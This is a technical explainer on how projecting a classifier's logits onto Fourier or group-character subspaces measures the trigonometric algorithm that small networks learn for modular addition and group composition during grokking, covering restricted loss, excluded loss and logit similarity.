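# Projecting a classifier's logits onto a subspace to measure one learned algorithm

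## Modular addition, grokking and what the logits contain

A neural network that adds numbers correctly may be applying a general rule, recalling sums from its training data, or doing some of each, and its accuracy on the training data would be the same in every case. Projecting a classifier's logits (the raw scores it gives to the possible answers) onto a subspace is a way to estimate how much of its output comes from one particular algorithm. The estimate requires a formula for the logits that algorithm would produce, so researchers developed the method on addition modulo a prime number, where they had such a formula.

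### The task and the classifier

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. It takes two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p−1, where p is a fixed whole number called the modulus, and gives the remainder after dividing a+b by p. For p = 113, 50 and 80 add up to 130, so the answer is 17.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tables of this kind. They gave each number to the network as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input shows that 7 is between 6 and 8, or that 112 is next to 0, so the network has to learn the structure of the numbers from how they combine. For p = 113, the table has only 113² = 12,769 pairs, so a researcher can run the network on every possible input.

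For each pair, the classifier produces 113 logits, one for each label c from 0 to 112, and predicts the label with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become the probabilities 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

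The network is trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. In the earlier example, the loss is 0.37 if the second label is correct and 2.30 if the third is. The loss keeps falling after every answer is right, because doubling all the logits doesn't change the predictions but makes them more confident. Training therefore continues to favor larger logits, which in most networks means larger weights.

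Weight decay pushes the other way by multiplying every weight at each update by a factor slightly below 1. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* gives this factor as 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With the usual values in this literature, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, the factor is 0.999, and a weight changed only by decay would lose almost two thirds of its size in a thousand updates. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) write weight decay as an extra term in the loss, equal to half the squared length of the vector of all weights. The two forces must balance wherever training settles.

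### Grokking

Power and colleagues used the name grokking for a jump in accuracy on unseen examples that comes long after a network fits its training data perfectly. Their most striking case was division modulo 97, with the network trained on half of the table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach a similar level.

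Most later work adopts the setting of *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on a random 30% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same proportions and reports about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. In the 2023 experiment, each update used the whole training set, so one epoch (one pass through the data) is one update. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

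The delay depends on the settings. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, it appeared when the network trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For p = 401, they could not produce grokking with 30% of the pairs, whatever the weight decay, probably because 30% of a much bigger table is a lot of data. Their addition networks never generalised without weight decay or some substitute for it, but Power and colleagues' division example did so without weight decay.

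He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, split grokking into three stages, using a smaller network and p = 23. At first, loss reduction dominates and the network memorises the training data. Then weight decay begins to prune while the loss still drives the weights up, and test loss drops sharply. In the last stage, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy to 100%.

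### Projections and waves

Two pieces of mathematics are needed to describe what a network has learned by the end of this process. The simpler one is orthogonal projection. Take the vector v = (3, 1) and the direction u = (1, 1). The projection of v onto u is the point on the line through u that lies closest to v, and the formula for it is

(v·u / u·u) u,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up. Here v·u = 3 + 1 = 4 and u·u = 2, so the projection is (2, 2). What remains of v is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to u because their dot product is zero. The squared lengths add up, 8 for the projection and 2 for the remainder against 10 for v, so the direction u accounts for 80% of the squared length of v. With several directions that are perpendicular to one another, one projects onto each and adds the results.

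However, a projection depends only on the final vector, not on how it was formed. Suppose (3, 1) is the sum of (1, 1), which lies along u, and (2, 0). The projection of (3, 1) onto u is still (2, 2), twice the first term, because (2, 0) also has a component of (1, 1) along u.

The same arithmetic works for longer lists of numbers, and the lists that matter here are waves. For a whole number k, let ω_k = 2πk/p, and write down cos(ω_k j) for j = 0, 1, …, p−1. The wave completes exactly k cycles over the p positions and then repeats, so it fits onto the integers modulo p without a seam. For p = 5 there are two different cosine waves:

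| j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(ω_1 j) | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| cos(ω_2 j) | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| sum | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Taking k = 3 gives the second wave again, and k = 4 gives the first. The two waves are perpendicular because their dot product is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. Together with the two matching sine waves and a constant list, they make five mutually perpendicular lists, which can be combined to build any list of five numbers in exactly one way. He et al. use the general form of this basis for odd primes p, which consists of a constant and (p−1)/2 pairs of cosine and sine waves. Rewriting a list in this basis is called the discrete Fourier transform.

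The bottom row of the table gives a hint of how waves can be used for addition. Position 0 is the only position where both cosines equal 1, so their sum has one clear peak there.

### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues analyzed their trained transformer and found that it adds by rotating. The number a corresponds to a point on a circle at angle ω_k a, and adding b rotates that point by a further ω_k b. When the sum passes p, the extra p adds k full turns, so the point lands at the remainder's position without a separate step. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to reading a clock.

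The computation starts in the embedding, the table that assigns a list of numbers to each input symbol. For a handful of frequencies ω_k, the embedding represents a by cos(ω_k a) and sin(ω_k a), and b likewise. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs by the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(ω_k(a+b)) = cos(ω_k a) cos(ω_k b) − sin(ω_k a) sin(ω_k b)

sin(ω_k(a+b)) = sin(ω_k a) cos(ω_k b) + cos(ω_k a) sin(ω_k b)

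These formulas require products, but much of what a network does is addition. The transformer's attention layer can compute products because it multiplies one quantity computed from the input by another. A layer of neurons can also compute them, for instance by squaring x + y, which produces the term 2xy.

To score a label c, the last part of the network turns the point back by ω_k c:

cos(ω_k(a+b−c)) = cos(ω_k(a+b)) cos(ω_k c) + sin(ω_k(a+b)) sin(ω_k c)

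For a given label, cos(ω_k c) and sin(ω_k c) are fixed numbers. The network can store them as weights, and this step is then only a weighted sum. Finally it adds the results for all its frequencies, so the logit for c is

Σ_k cos(ω_k(a+b−c)).

This depends on a, b and c only through the offset d = a+b−c modulo p, which is zero exactly when c is the correct label. When d = 0, every cosine equals 1.

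A single frequency would in principle be enough, since for prime p no wrong label scores 1, but the margin would be very small. In the earlier example, a = 50, b = 80 and the correct label is 17. With only the frequency k = 14, the label 9, which has offset 8, is 14 × 8 / 113 = 112/113 of a turn away, so its cosine is 0.998. Other frequencies are no better, because 113 is prime and changing k therefore only reorders the wrong labels' scores. The highest of them is always only 0.0015 below the correct label's score.

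Adding a second frequency, k = 35, increases the correct label's lead over the closest wrong label from 0.0015 to about 0.045. At offset 8, this frequency makes about 2.48 turns, which is almost half a turn out of phase, so its cosine is −0.990. The total for the label 9 drops to 0.008, while the correct label scores 2. The two frequencies are much less effective at offset 16, which belongs to the label 1. Their cosines there are 0.994 and 0.962, which add up to 1.96, the highest total of any wrong label. A third frequency, k = 52, helps because it contributes −0.65 at that offset.

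The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used five frequencies, which they call key frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on all five, the correct label scores 5 and no wrong label scores above 2.59. The size of this lead matters because softmax depends on the differences between logits. To put the correct logit 10 ahead of every other, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosines by about 6,500, while a network with these five would have to multiply them by a little over 4. Four further networks, trained from other random starting points, each learned three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network.

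The sum of cosines is still the accepted description of what these networks compute, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adopts it unchanged from earlier work. It is an idealisation, because trained networks weight their frequencies unequally and the multiplication can leave by-products. He and colleagues proved that in an idealised two-layer network whose neurons square their input, smaller peaks remain at the labels 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the correct label, even when the network uses every frequency. These peaks don't change the answer, but they are part of the logits and are not a function of the offset.

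### Two kinds of circuit

Before the jump in test accuracy, the same network gets its training answers in some other way. Varma and colleagues use the word "circuit" for an internal mechanism that runs all the way from inputs to logits. Such a circuit is itself a classifier, with its own logits and accuracy. An algorithm is more abstract, because many circuits can carry out the same one, for example with different key frequencies.

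Their account of grokking involves two families of circuits. A generalising circuit answers both training examples and unseen inputs correctly, and in modular addition it carries out the trigonometric algorithm. A memorising circuit is right only on the training examples, except that it may also get (b, a) right when the network has seen only (a, b). Nobody has a formula for a memorising circuit's logits comparable to the sum of cosines. He and colleagues observed the correct answers on swapped inputs in their network, where they are unavoidable because the network adds the representations of its two inputs before doing anything else, which removes their order. Varma and colleagues distinguish memorisation that treats the two orders alike from memorisation that does not, and count both as memorising.

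A network can contain both kinds of circuit at once, and test accuracy is a poor measure of their relative strength. Suppose, as a simplification, that their logits add. The generalising circuit adds 4 to the correct label on every pair. The memorising circuit adds 6 to the correct label on training pairs and 6 to some wrong label on unseen pairs. Training accuracy is then perfect, but test accuracy is zero because the wrong label has the higher logit on every unseen pair. Test accuracy would also be zero if the network had only the memorising circuit. If the generalising circuit's contribution gradually rises to 5.1 while the memorising circuit's falls to 4.9, the logits change smoothly, but test accuracy jumps to 100% when the two contributions cross.

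## 2022 to early 2023: removing frequencies from the logits

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, found a way to estimate how much of a network's output comes from the trigonometric algorithm and when in training the algorithm took over. They deleted the algorithm's frequencies from the logits and observed how the loss changed. The work first appeared in August 2022 as a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In January 2023, Nanda and colleagues published a fuller version, which added checks on networks with other random starting points, sizes and moduli.

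### Taking the logits apart

For a single label, such as c = 17, running the network on every pair gives 12,769 logits, which fill a square table with a along one side and b along the other. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of patterns, each of which is a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. For p = 113, each input has 113 waves (a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines), so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 patterns, as many as the table has entries. Like the one-dimensional waves, the patterns are perpendicular to one another, so a researcher can set one pattern's coefficient to zero without changing the others. Keeping a few patterns and zeroing the rest is an orthogonal projection.

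The trigonometric algorithm predicts that almost all the coefficients are zero. For one frequency, the table for label c should be cos(ω_k(a+b−c)), which expands to

cos(ω_k c) [cos(ω_k a) cos(ω_k b) − sin(ω_k a) sin(ω_k b)] + sin(ω_k c) [sin(ω_k a) cos(ω_k b) + cos(ω_k a) sin(ω_k b)].

Each key frequency contributes only four of the 12,769 patterns, and the label affects only their coefficients, so five key frequencies should give 20 patterns. Nanda and colleagues found that the 20 predicted patterns were the only ones of significant size in the finished network, whose key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

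A stricter test treats all labels together. Stacking every logit on every input gives one vector Z with 113³ = 1,442,897 entries, and the algorithm predicts that

Z ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(ω_k(a+b−c)),

with one coefficient α_k for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues chose the five coefficients by least squares, which makes the total squared error as small as possible. Since the five cosine vectors are perpendicular to one another, this is again a projection. The fit explained 95% of the variance of the logits, and using it in place of the real logits lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

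That fivefold drop in loss requires only a small increase in how far the correct logit is ahead of the others, and the network answers correctly either way. When the loss is this small, it roughly equals the sum of e^(−lead) over the wrong labels, where the lead is the correct logit minus the wrong label's logit. The leads are already somewhere between 15 and 20, and increasing them by about 1.6 divides the loss by five. Still, the improvement means that the discarded 5% of the variance was on balance slightly harmful.

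The 95% figure doesn't hold for every network that adds correctly. Nanda and colleagues trained six more networks on between 40% and 90% of the pairs. In five of them, the key cosines explained 91% to 99% of the variance. In the sixth, which had only two key frequencies, they explained 64%, even though its test accuracy was above 99.95%. They also explained only 71% to 74% in three networks trained with light dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) instead of weight decay. Evidently, a network can give the right answers even when its logits contain much besides the fitted cosines.

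### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then built two measures that they could apply at any point in training.

Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the part of the logits that the algorithm would produce. To isolate that part, one transforms the table of logits for each label, keeps the constant pattern and the 20 patterns for the key frequencies, and sets everything else to zero. If restricted loss is low, these patterns are enough to give the right answers.

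Excluded loss, conversely, is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the logits. If it is low, the network can still answer its training examples without the trigonometric algorithm, presumably because it has memorised them.

Restricting the loss to training pairs matters because a memorising circuit doesn't help on unseen pairs. On unseen pairs, the loss after the removal would be high however little the network had relied on the generalising circuit. On training pairs, it depends on how well the memorising circuit performs alone. The calculation still uses the logits on unseen pairs, because the transform requires the whole table.

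In the 2022 post, Nanda and Lieberum removed one frequency at a time. The paper removes all the key frequencies together, which is a much harsher test. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, repeated the analysis on what appears to be the same trained network and removed the contribution of one frequency's neurons at a time. The loss rose from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 0.0002 and 0.024, depending on the frequency. Even at a loss of 0.024, the network gives the correct label a probability of about 98% on a typical pair, so the other four frequencies are enough to find the answer. In four further networks, where Nanda and colleagues removed all the key frequencies at once, the loss rose to between 6.5 and 11. Giving every label the same probability would produce a loss of only 4.7, so the remaining logits favoured wrong labels.

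Both measures depend on the assumption that a memorising solution is spread over the Fourier patterns, so that deleting a few of them leaves it mostly intact. Nanda and colleagues give this as the idea behind excluded loss but don't measure the spread. If it were perfectly even, 20 patterns would contain only 0.16% of the solution's squared length. It can't be exactly even, because memorised answers to training pairs are correct, and correct answers follow the sum a+b.

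### Forty patterns, twenty or ten

The paper isn't entirely consistent about what it keeps. Its definition of restricted loss keeps a constant and 20 patterns, but an ablation a few pages earlier (a test that deletes part of a network's computation) keeps 40 patterns, which the paper doesn't list, and zeroes the rest.

Balcells's replication suggests a likely explanation. It uses teaching materials from the ARENA programming course, and he credits Nanda with most of the code that tracks the network through training. That code sorts the patterns at each frequency into a constant and eight others. Four are waves in a single input: cos(ω_k a), sin(ω_k a), cos(ω_k b) and sin(ω_k b). The other four are the products that appear in the formula for the logits. Across five frequencies, all eight patterns give 40 directions, and the four products alone give 20. If this reading is right, the ablation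 kept everything at the key frequencies, while restricted loss keeps only the products.

The 20 products still allow logits that the algorithm would not produce. In the formula above, cos(ω_k a) cos(ω_k b) and sin(ω_k a) sin(ω_k b) have opposite signs. If a network gave them the same sign, they would add up to cos(ω_k(a−b)), which depends on the difference of the inputs and doesn't help find their sum. The code in Balcells's replication excludes this term by keeping only two directions per frequency, cos(ω_k(a+b)) and sin(ω_k(a+b)), or ten in total. It also has a "bias correction" setting that presumably adds the constant back.

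These choices affect the numbers:

| What remains of the logits | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patterns per label | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 directions per label, waves in a+b only | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 cosines fitted to all labels together | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the middle row, which averages over all pairs, keeping 40 patterns reduces the loss by 70% and keeping ten directions reduces it by more than 99%. This suggests that the extra patterns at the key frequencies were raising the loss. A tighter restriction doesn't always lower the loss, however, since the five cosines are the narrowest choice and do worse than the ten directions.

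The last row differs from the others in how it treats the labels. Restricted loss limits how the logits may vary with a and b, but each of the 113 labels has its own 21 coefficients, for a total of 2,373, while the cosine fit has only five. A pattern can therefore remain after the restriction even if it doesn't have the form cos(ω_k(a+b−c)). This hardly matters at the end of training. Nanda and colleagues found that waves in c at the five key frequencies could then reproduce the matrix that turns the neurons' activity into logits, and the error was below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Earlier in training, the matrix was much less concentrated on a few frequencies, so the difference may be larger.

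Restricted loss also discards part of the generalising circuit's output, so not everything it removes is memorisation. In the idealised network of He and colleagues, the smaller peaks at the labels 2a and 2b belong to the generalising circuit. Each peak depends on only one of the inputs, so it consists of single-input waves, which restricted loss discards.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues call the two losses progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before an abrupt change and are causally linked to it. They computed both throughout their main network's training run, which they divided into three phases, after which everything was stable. The table also lists the sum of the squared weights.

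| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | stays high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Squared weights | rise | fall | fall sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls together with training loss, so removing the frequencies that will later matter does not hurt the network's performance. After epoch 1,400, training loss stays flat while excluded loss climbs, which means that the network gives the same answers on its training pairs but relies more and more on the key frequencies to produce them. Test loss does not reflect this change for another 8,000 epochs. In the paper's interpretation, the generalising circuit is in place by then, and test loss improves suddenly when weight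 decay removes the memorised answers that had been masking it.

Several details support this account. When Balcells kept only the ten sum waves, the loss began to fall before the full network's test loss did. The full network's test loss was 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than this restricted loss during the jump, and about 230 times higher afterwards. His plots also show that the squared weights shrank by a factor of about 3.5 between the end of memorisation and the end of grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, it never generalised and its excluded loss never rose. Four more networks with other random starting points went through the same three phases. All of them finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later transitions came at different times.

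Excluded loss relies on hindsight, since the key frequencies come from the finished network and nobody could have identified them at epoch 2,000. Nanda and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. The resulting curves looked broadly similar.

Balcells also found that the loss from the sum waves alone was the same on the training pairs as on all pairs, and concluded that these waves serve only the general solution. That doesn't follow, because keeping only waves in a+b gives all pairs with the same sum identical logits, whether or not the network trained on them. The two losses would be nearly equal even if memorised answers had contributed heavily to the waves.

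How complete the circuit appears before grokking depends on which curve is used. The paper says that the circuit forms well before grokking, and excluded loss supports this, since it has stopped rising by epoch 9,400. Restricted loss supports it less clearly, because it starts to fall early but its curve bends when grokking begins, and it keeps falling throughout cleanup. Nanda and Lieberum originally drew the phase boundaries differently, with interpolation between two solutions from epoch 1,000 to 9,000, rapid development of the generalising circuit from 8,000 to 12,000, and cleanup from 9,000 to 13,000. On that account, the circuit is still developing quickly when test loss begins to drop. It is therefore safer to claim only that the network relies on the trigonometric waves for its training answers long before its test accuracy improves, since the circuit may still be incomplete at that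 point.

### Why a weak circuit would grow

In a comment under the 2022 post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked why the generalising circuit would grow at all while it was still weak. Suppose a network has memorised its training data and also contains a generalising circuit that barely works. Strengthening that circuit takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The network could compensate by shrinking its memorised part, but then the training loss should go up, because the generalising circuit is still too weak to replace memorisation.

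Nanda replied that he thought the network did shrink its memorised part at the same time, which he found very surprising. His evidence was that excluded loss rises smoothly throughout that period. He called the simultaneous shrinking a hypothesis and said he hadn't looked into it deeply enough to be confident.

This is a reason to believe that the exchange happens, but it doesn't explain why the exchange would reduce the total weight. Part of the explanation is that the general mechanism can help without fully replacing the memorised part. If the logits of the two circuits add, as in the simplified example of the previous section, a general mechanism that adds 0.1 to the correct label's lead allows the memorised part to contribute 0.1 less with no change in training loss. Whether this reduces the total weight depends on how much weight each circuit needs to produce that 0.1. The general mechanism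 has an advantage because the same few waves help on all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs. However, excluded loss doesn't measure how much weight each circuit needs, so it can't show whether the exchange reduces the total.

Kokotajlo's point is strongest at the start of training, when the parts of the circuit would be useful only in combination. Waves in the embedding are of little use unless something multiplies them and the output weights use the products. Nanda and Lieberum favoured a lottery ticket explanation, in which random initial weights already contain faint versions of many circuits and training amplifies the useful ones. In his reply, Nanda pointed to a video by Eric Michaud in which the embedding of an untrained network already looks roughly like a circle when viewed along the two main axes of the trained embedding. He also admitted that the evidence for this explanation over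 a lucky random walk early in training was fairly weak.

The idea has gained support since then. Balcells found that two of the five key frequencies were already visible as small peaks in the embedding after 200 epochs. He and colleagues proved a version of the idea for a two-layer network that starts from small random weights. Within each neuron, all frequencies grow in parallel, and none needs a finished circuit before it can grow. The frequency that starts out larger and has better-aligned input and output waves pulls ahead and ends up dominating the neuron.

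### Structure during memorisation

If the winning frequencies are ahead from the start, part of the generalising circuit should already exist when the network has only just memorised its training data. Swaroop (2026) tested this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* by examining the weights instead of the logits. His networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. He saved each network when its training accuracy first reached 99%, at which point its accuracy on unseen pairs was zero.

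Each hidden neuron has one list of weights for a, one for b and one for the labels. Swaroop took the strongest frequency in the list for a, and the phase (the sideways shift) of the strongest wave in each of the three lists. He then built a new network by replacing the learned weights with clean waves that had this frequency and these phases, all with the same amplitude and no offsets. Without further training, the rebuilt networks answered 81% of the unseen pairs correctly when all the waves were cosines, and 85% when the input waves were square waves, which resemble what his networks eventually learn. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, which is chance.

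However, the rebuilding itself contributes a lot to the 85% accuracy. Swaroop also made networks from scratch, with random phases for the two inputs and an output phase equal to their sum, which makes a neuron's wave peak at the correct label. With 256 neurons and square input waves, these networks got 98% of the answers right without any learned weights. The 85% is therefore mainly evidence that many neurons already satisfy the phase relation when the network has just memorised its data. Training produced this relation, as the control with random weights confirms. The phases were largely right but the strengths were not, since accuracy fell to between 37% and 63%, depending on the setting, when Swaroop put the learned amplitudes and offsets back into the rebuilt networks.

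This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' description of the final frequencies as unused during memorisation. Restricted loss is computed from the logits the network produces, including its badly balanced amplitudes, so it can stay high while the phases in the weights are already correct. The frequencies can therefore be unused even though their structure is already present. The two networks also differ in architecture, and nobody has yet applied Swaroop's procedure to the transformer.

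Such structure also does not mean that a network will later generalise. Swaroop trained other networks after replacing 30% of the training labels with random wrong ones. They never generalised, ending with 0.4% accuracy on unseen pairs, but rebuilding them from their final frequencies and phases gave 96%. The procedure can also fail on accurate networks. Networks with a different activation function, tanh, reached over 99% accuracy before rebuilding and only about 1% after, because many of their phases differ from the expected relation by half a turn.

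He and colleagues also place Fourier structure in the memorisation stage, but their account of what follows is harder to reconcile with the 2023 phases. They trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. After memorisation, their network had what they call a perturbed Fourier solution, which fits the training data and fails elsewhere. Test loss dropped sharply in the second of their three stages, which lasted until about step 10,000, while the total size of the weights was still growing. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the weights had been shrinking since epoch 1,400 and shrank fastest during the transition. The transition can therefore happen without a fall in total weight, though the two experiments differ in too many settings to say which is responsible.

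Their account also casts doubt on the assumption behind excluded loss. If memorisation consists of the right waves plus impurities, deleting the right waves will damage it too. These smaller networks also have no small set of key frequencies to delete. When He and colleagues trained on the complete table for p = 23, the network's neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, and Swaroop's neurons for p = 97 were spread roughly evenly over all 48. One can still remove the four products for every frequency, but for p = 23 that means removing 44 of 529 patterns, or 8%, compared with 0.16% in the original experiment.

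Nanda later reviewed the post and called its techniques "super specific to modular addition + Fourier stuff" and not very useful on real models. Other researchers have adapted restricted loss to subtraction and to other groups, but it always requires knowing in advance which components of the logits to keep.

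## February 2023: from cosines to group characters

For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues learned which components of the logits to keep by reverse-engineering a trained network. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that they could use representation theory, a branch of mathematics, to predict these components for a much larger family of tasks that includes modular addition. They wanted to test whether networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms, so they needed many tasks whose expected logits they could write down beforehand.

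### Groups, representations and characters

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, in which the identity is 0 and the inverse of c is −c. The group S5 consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition. In both groups, the classifier is given a and b and must find the label c equal to their combination, written ab.

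A representation ρ assigns a square matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For S5, the obvious choice is the five-by-five matrices of zeros and ones that rearrange a list of five numbers. These matrices never change a list whose entries are all equal, and splitting off that direction gives the standard representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. The sign representation assigns a single number, +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The standard and sign representations are irreducible, meaning they can't be split further. S5 has seven irreducible representations, including the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element.

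The character χ(g) of an element g is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. A shuffling matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for every object that stays in place, so its trace is the number of those objects. The standard character is that number minus 1.

| Rearrangement | How many | Standard character | Sign character |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves everything in place | 1 | 4 | 1 |
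| swaps two objects | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| swaps two separate pairs | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| cycles three objects | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| cycles three, swaps the other two | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| cycles four objects | 30 | 0 | −1 |
| cycles all five | 24 | −1 | 1 |

A character χ takes its maximum value at the identity, and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab. A network can therefore score each label c by χ(abc⁻¹). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do this in three steps. The embedding looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and the output weights, which contain ρ(c⁻¹), compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

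In the table, the standard character alone gives the correct label a score of 4 and the ten closest wrong labels a score of 2. The sign character alone can't identify the correct label, because 60 labels tie for the highest score, but it lowers the scores of those ten wrong labels. If its weight is at least half that of the standard character, the closest wrong labels are the twenty in the fourth row, and the correct label's lead grows from 2 to 3.

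For addition modulo p, the representation with frequency ω_k turns the number j into a rotation by the angle ω_k j. The rotation matrix has cos(ω_k j) twice on its diagonal, and abc⁻¹ becomes a+b−c, so

χ_k(abc⁻¹) = 2cos(ω_k(a+b−c)).

This is the wave from the trigonometric algorithm, apart from a factor of 2, which doesn't change its direction. Choosing key frequencies is the same as choosing representations. Later theory, such as *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), also treats modular addition as one example of combining group elements.

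### Logit similarity

For S5, the logit vector Z has 120³ = 1,728,000 entries. Chughtai and colleagues first subtract the average logit for each input pair, because softmax ignores it. They then compare Z with the vector X_ρ, whose entries are χ(abc⁻¹) for the representation ρ. The logit similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

(Z·X_ρ) / (|Z| |X_ρ|).

After the subtraction, this is also their correlation. In a small replication on addition modulo 113 (*A short replication of Bilal Chughtai's paper "A Toy Model of Universality"*), mapreader4 (2024) also found some similarity with the trivial representation, as one would expect if the average were still in the logits.

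The characters of different irreducible representations are perpendicular. For the two in the table, multiplying each row's two characters together and by its number of rearrangements, then summing over the rows, gives 4 − 20 + 0 + 20 + 20 + 0 − 24 = 0. For any fixed a and b, abc⁻¹ equals each of the 120 elements exactly once as c varies, so the long vectors are perpendicular too. The square of each similarity is therefore that character's share of the squared length of Z, and the shares of different characters can be added.

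The main S5 network had a similarity of 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character and zero with the others. The squares of the first two, 0.588 and 0.259, add up to 0.847, which matches the reported 84.8% of the variance within rounding. In September 2023, Varma and colleagues built on this comparison by projecting all p³ logits of modular addition networks.

This network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and trained on 40% of the 14,400 input pairs. Keeping only the two character directions cut its test loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also report that removing the remaining 15% of the logits left the loss unchanged. Taken literally, these are the same operation, so "unchanged" presumably means "no worse". Removing the sign character raised the loss to 0.0006. Removing the standard character raised it to 7.23, well above the 4.79 that equal probabilities for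 all labels would give. As the table suggests, the standard character thus identifies the answer, and the sign character widens its lead over the other labels.

Unlike excluded loss, logit similarity also doesn't require hindsight, because a researcher can compare the logits with every character at every point in training. In the main network, the sign character appeared around epoch 250 and the standard character around epoch 50,000, but test loss fell sharply only after epoch 87,000. A network trained from another random starting point grokked twice. Its test loss fell, levelled off while a five-dimensional representation formed around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

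The method uses only the network's outputs, which makes it easy to apply but means the similarity doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the outputs of a network that sorts permutations into subsets would correlate with the characters too.

### Cutting the hidden layer

Chughtai and colleagues computed restricted and excluded loss by altering the activity of the hidden neurons. For restricted loss, they kept only the part that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the key representations and passed it to the output weights. In the main S5 network, this part has 17 dimensions, 16 for the entries of the standard matrix and one for the sign. For excluded loss, they removed the same part and measured the loss on the training pairs.

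They state that this assumes the memorising algorithm has no privileged subspace in the hidden layer. If memorised answers were concentrated in those 17 dimensions, restricted loss would keep them and excluded loss would delete them along with the general solution. The assumption plays the same role as the earlier one that memorisation is spread over the Fourier patterns. *How a network learns a finite group*, a forum post about its author's first interpretability project, gives weak support for the hidden-layer assumption. When a network had only memorised addition modulo 113, its embedding was spread almost evenly over the frequencies. However, one frequency was already slightly ahead, and it was among the three that later dominated. This evidence also comes from the embedding rather than the hidden layer.

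Chughtai and colleagues repeated the measurements on seven groups, using four MLPs (networks without attention) and four transformers for each group. C113 and C118 are addition modulo 113 and 118. D59 and D61 contain the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. S5 and S6 contain the rearrangements of five and six objects, and A5 contains the even rearrangements, which make up half of S5. The losses in the table are averages over four networks.

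| Group | Logit variance explained by characters | MLP: test loss | MLP: restricted loss | Transformer: test loss | Transformer: restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 93–98% | 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.88 × 10⁻³ | 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.12 × 10⁻² |
| C118 | 97–99% | 5.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.60 × 10⁻³ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.55 × 10⁻¹ |
| D59 | 46–68% | 6.34 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.82 × 10⁻⁵ |
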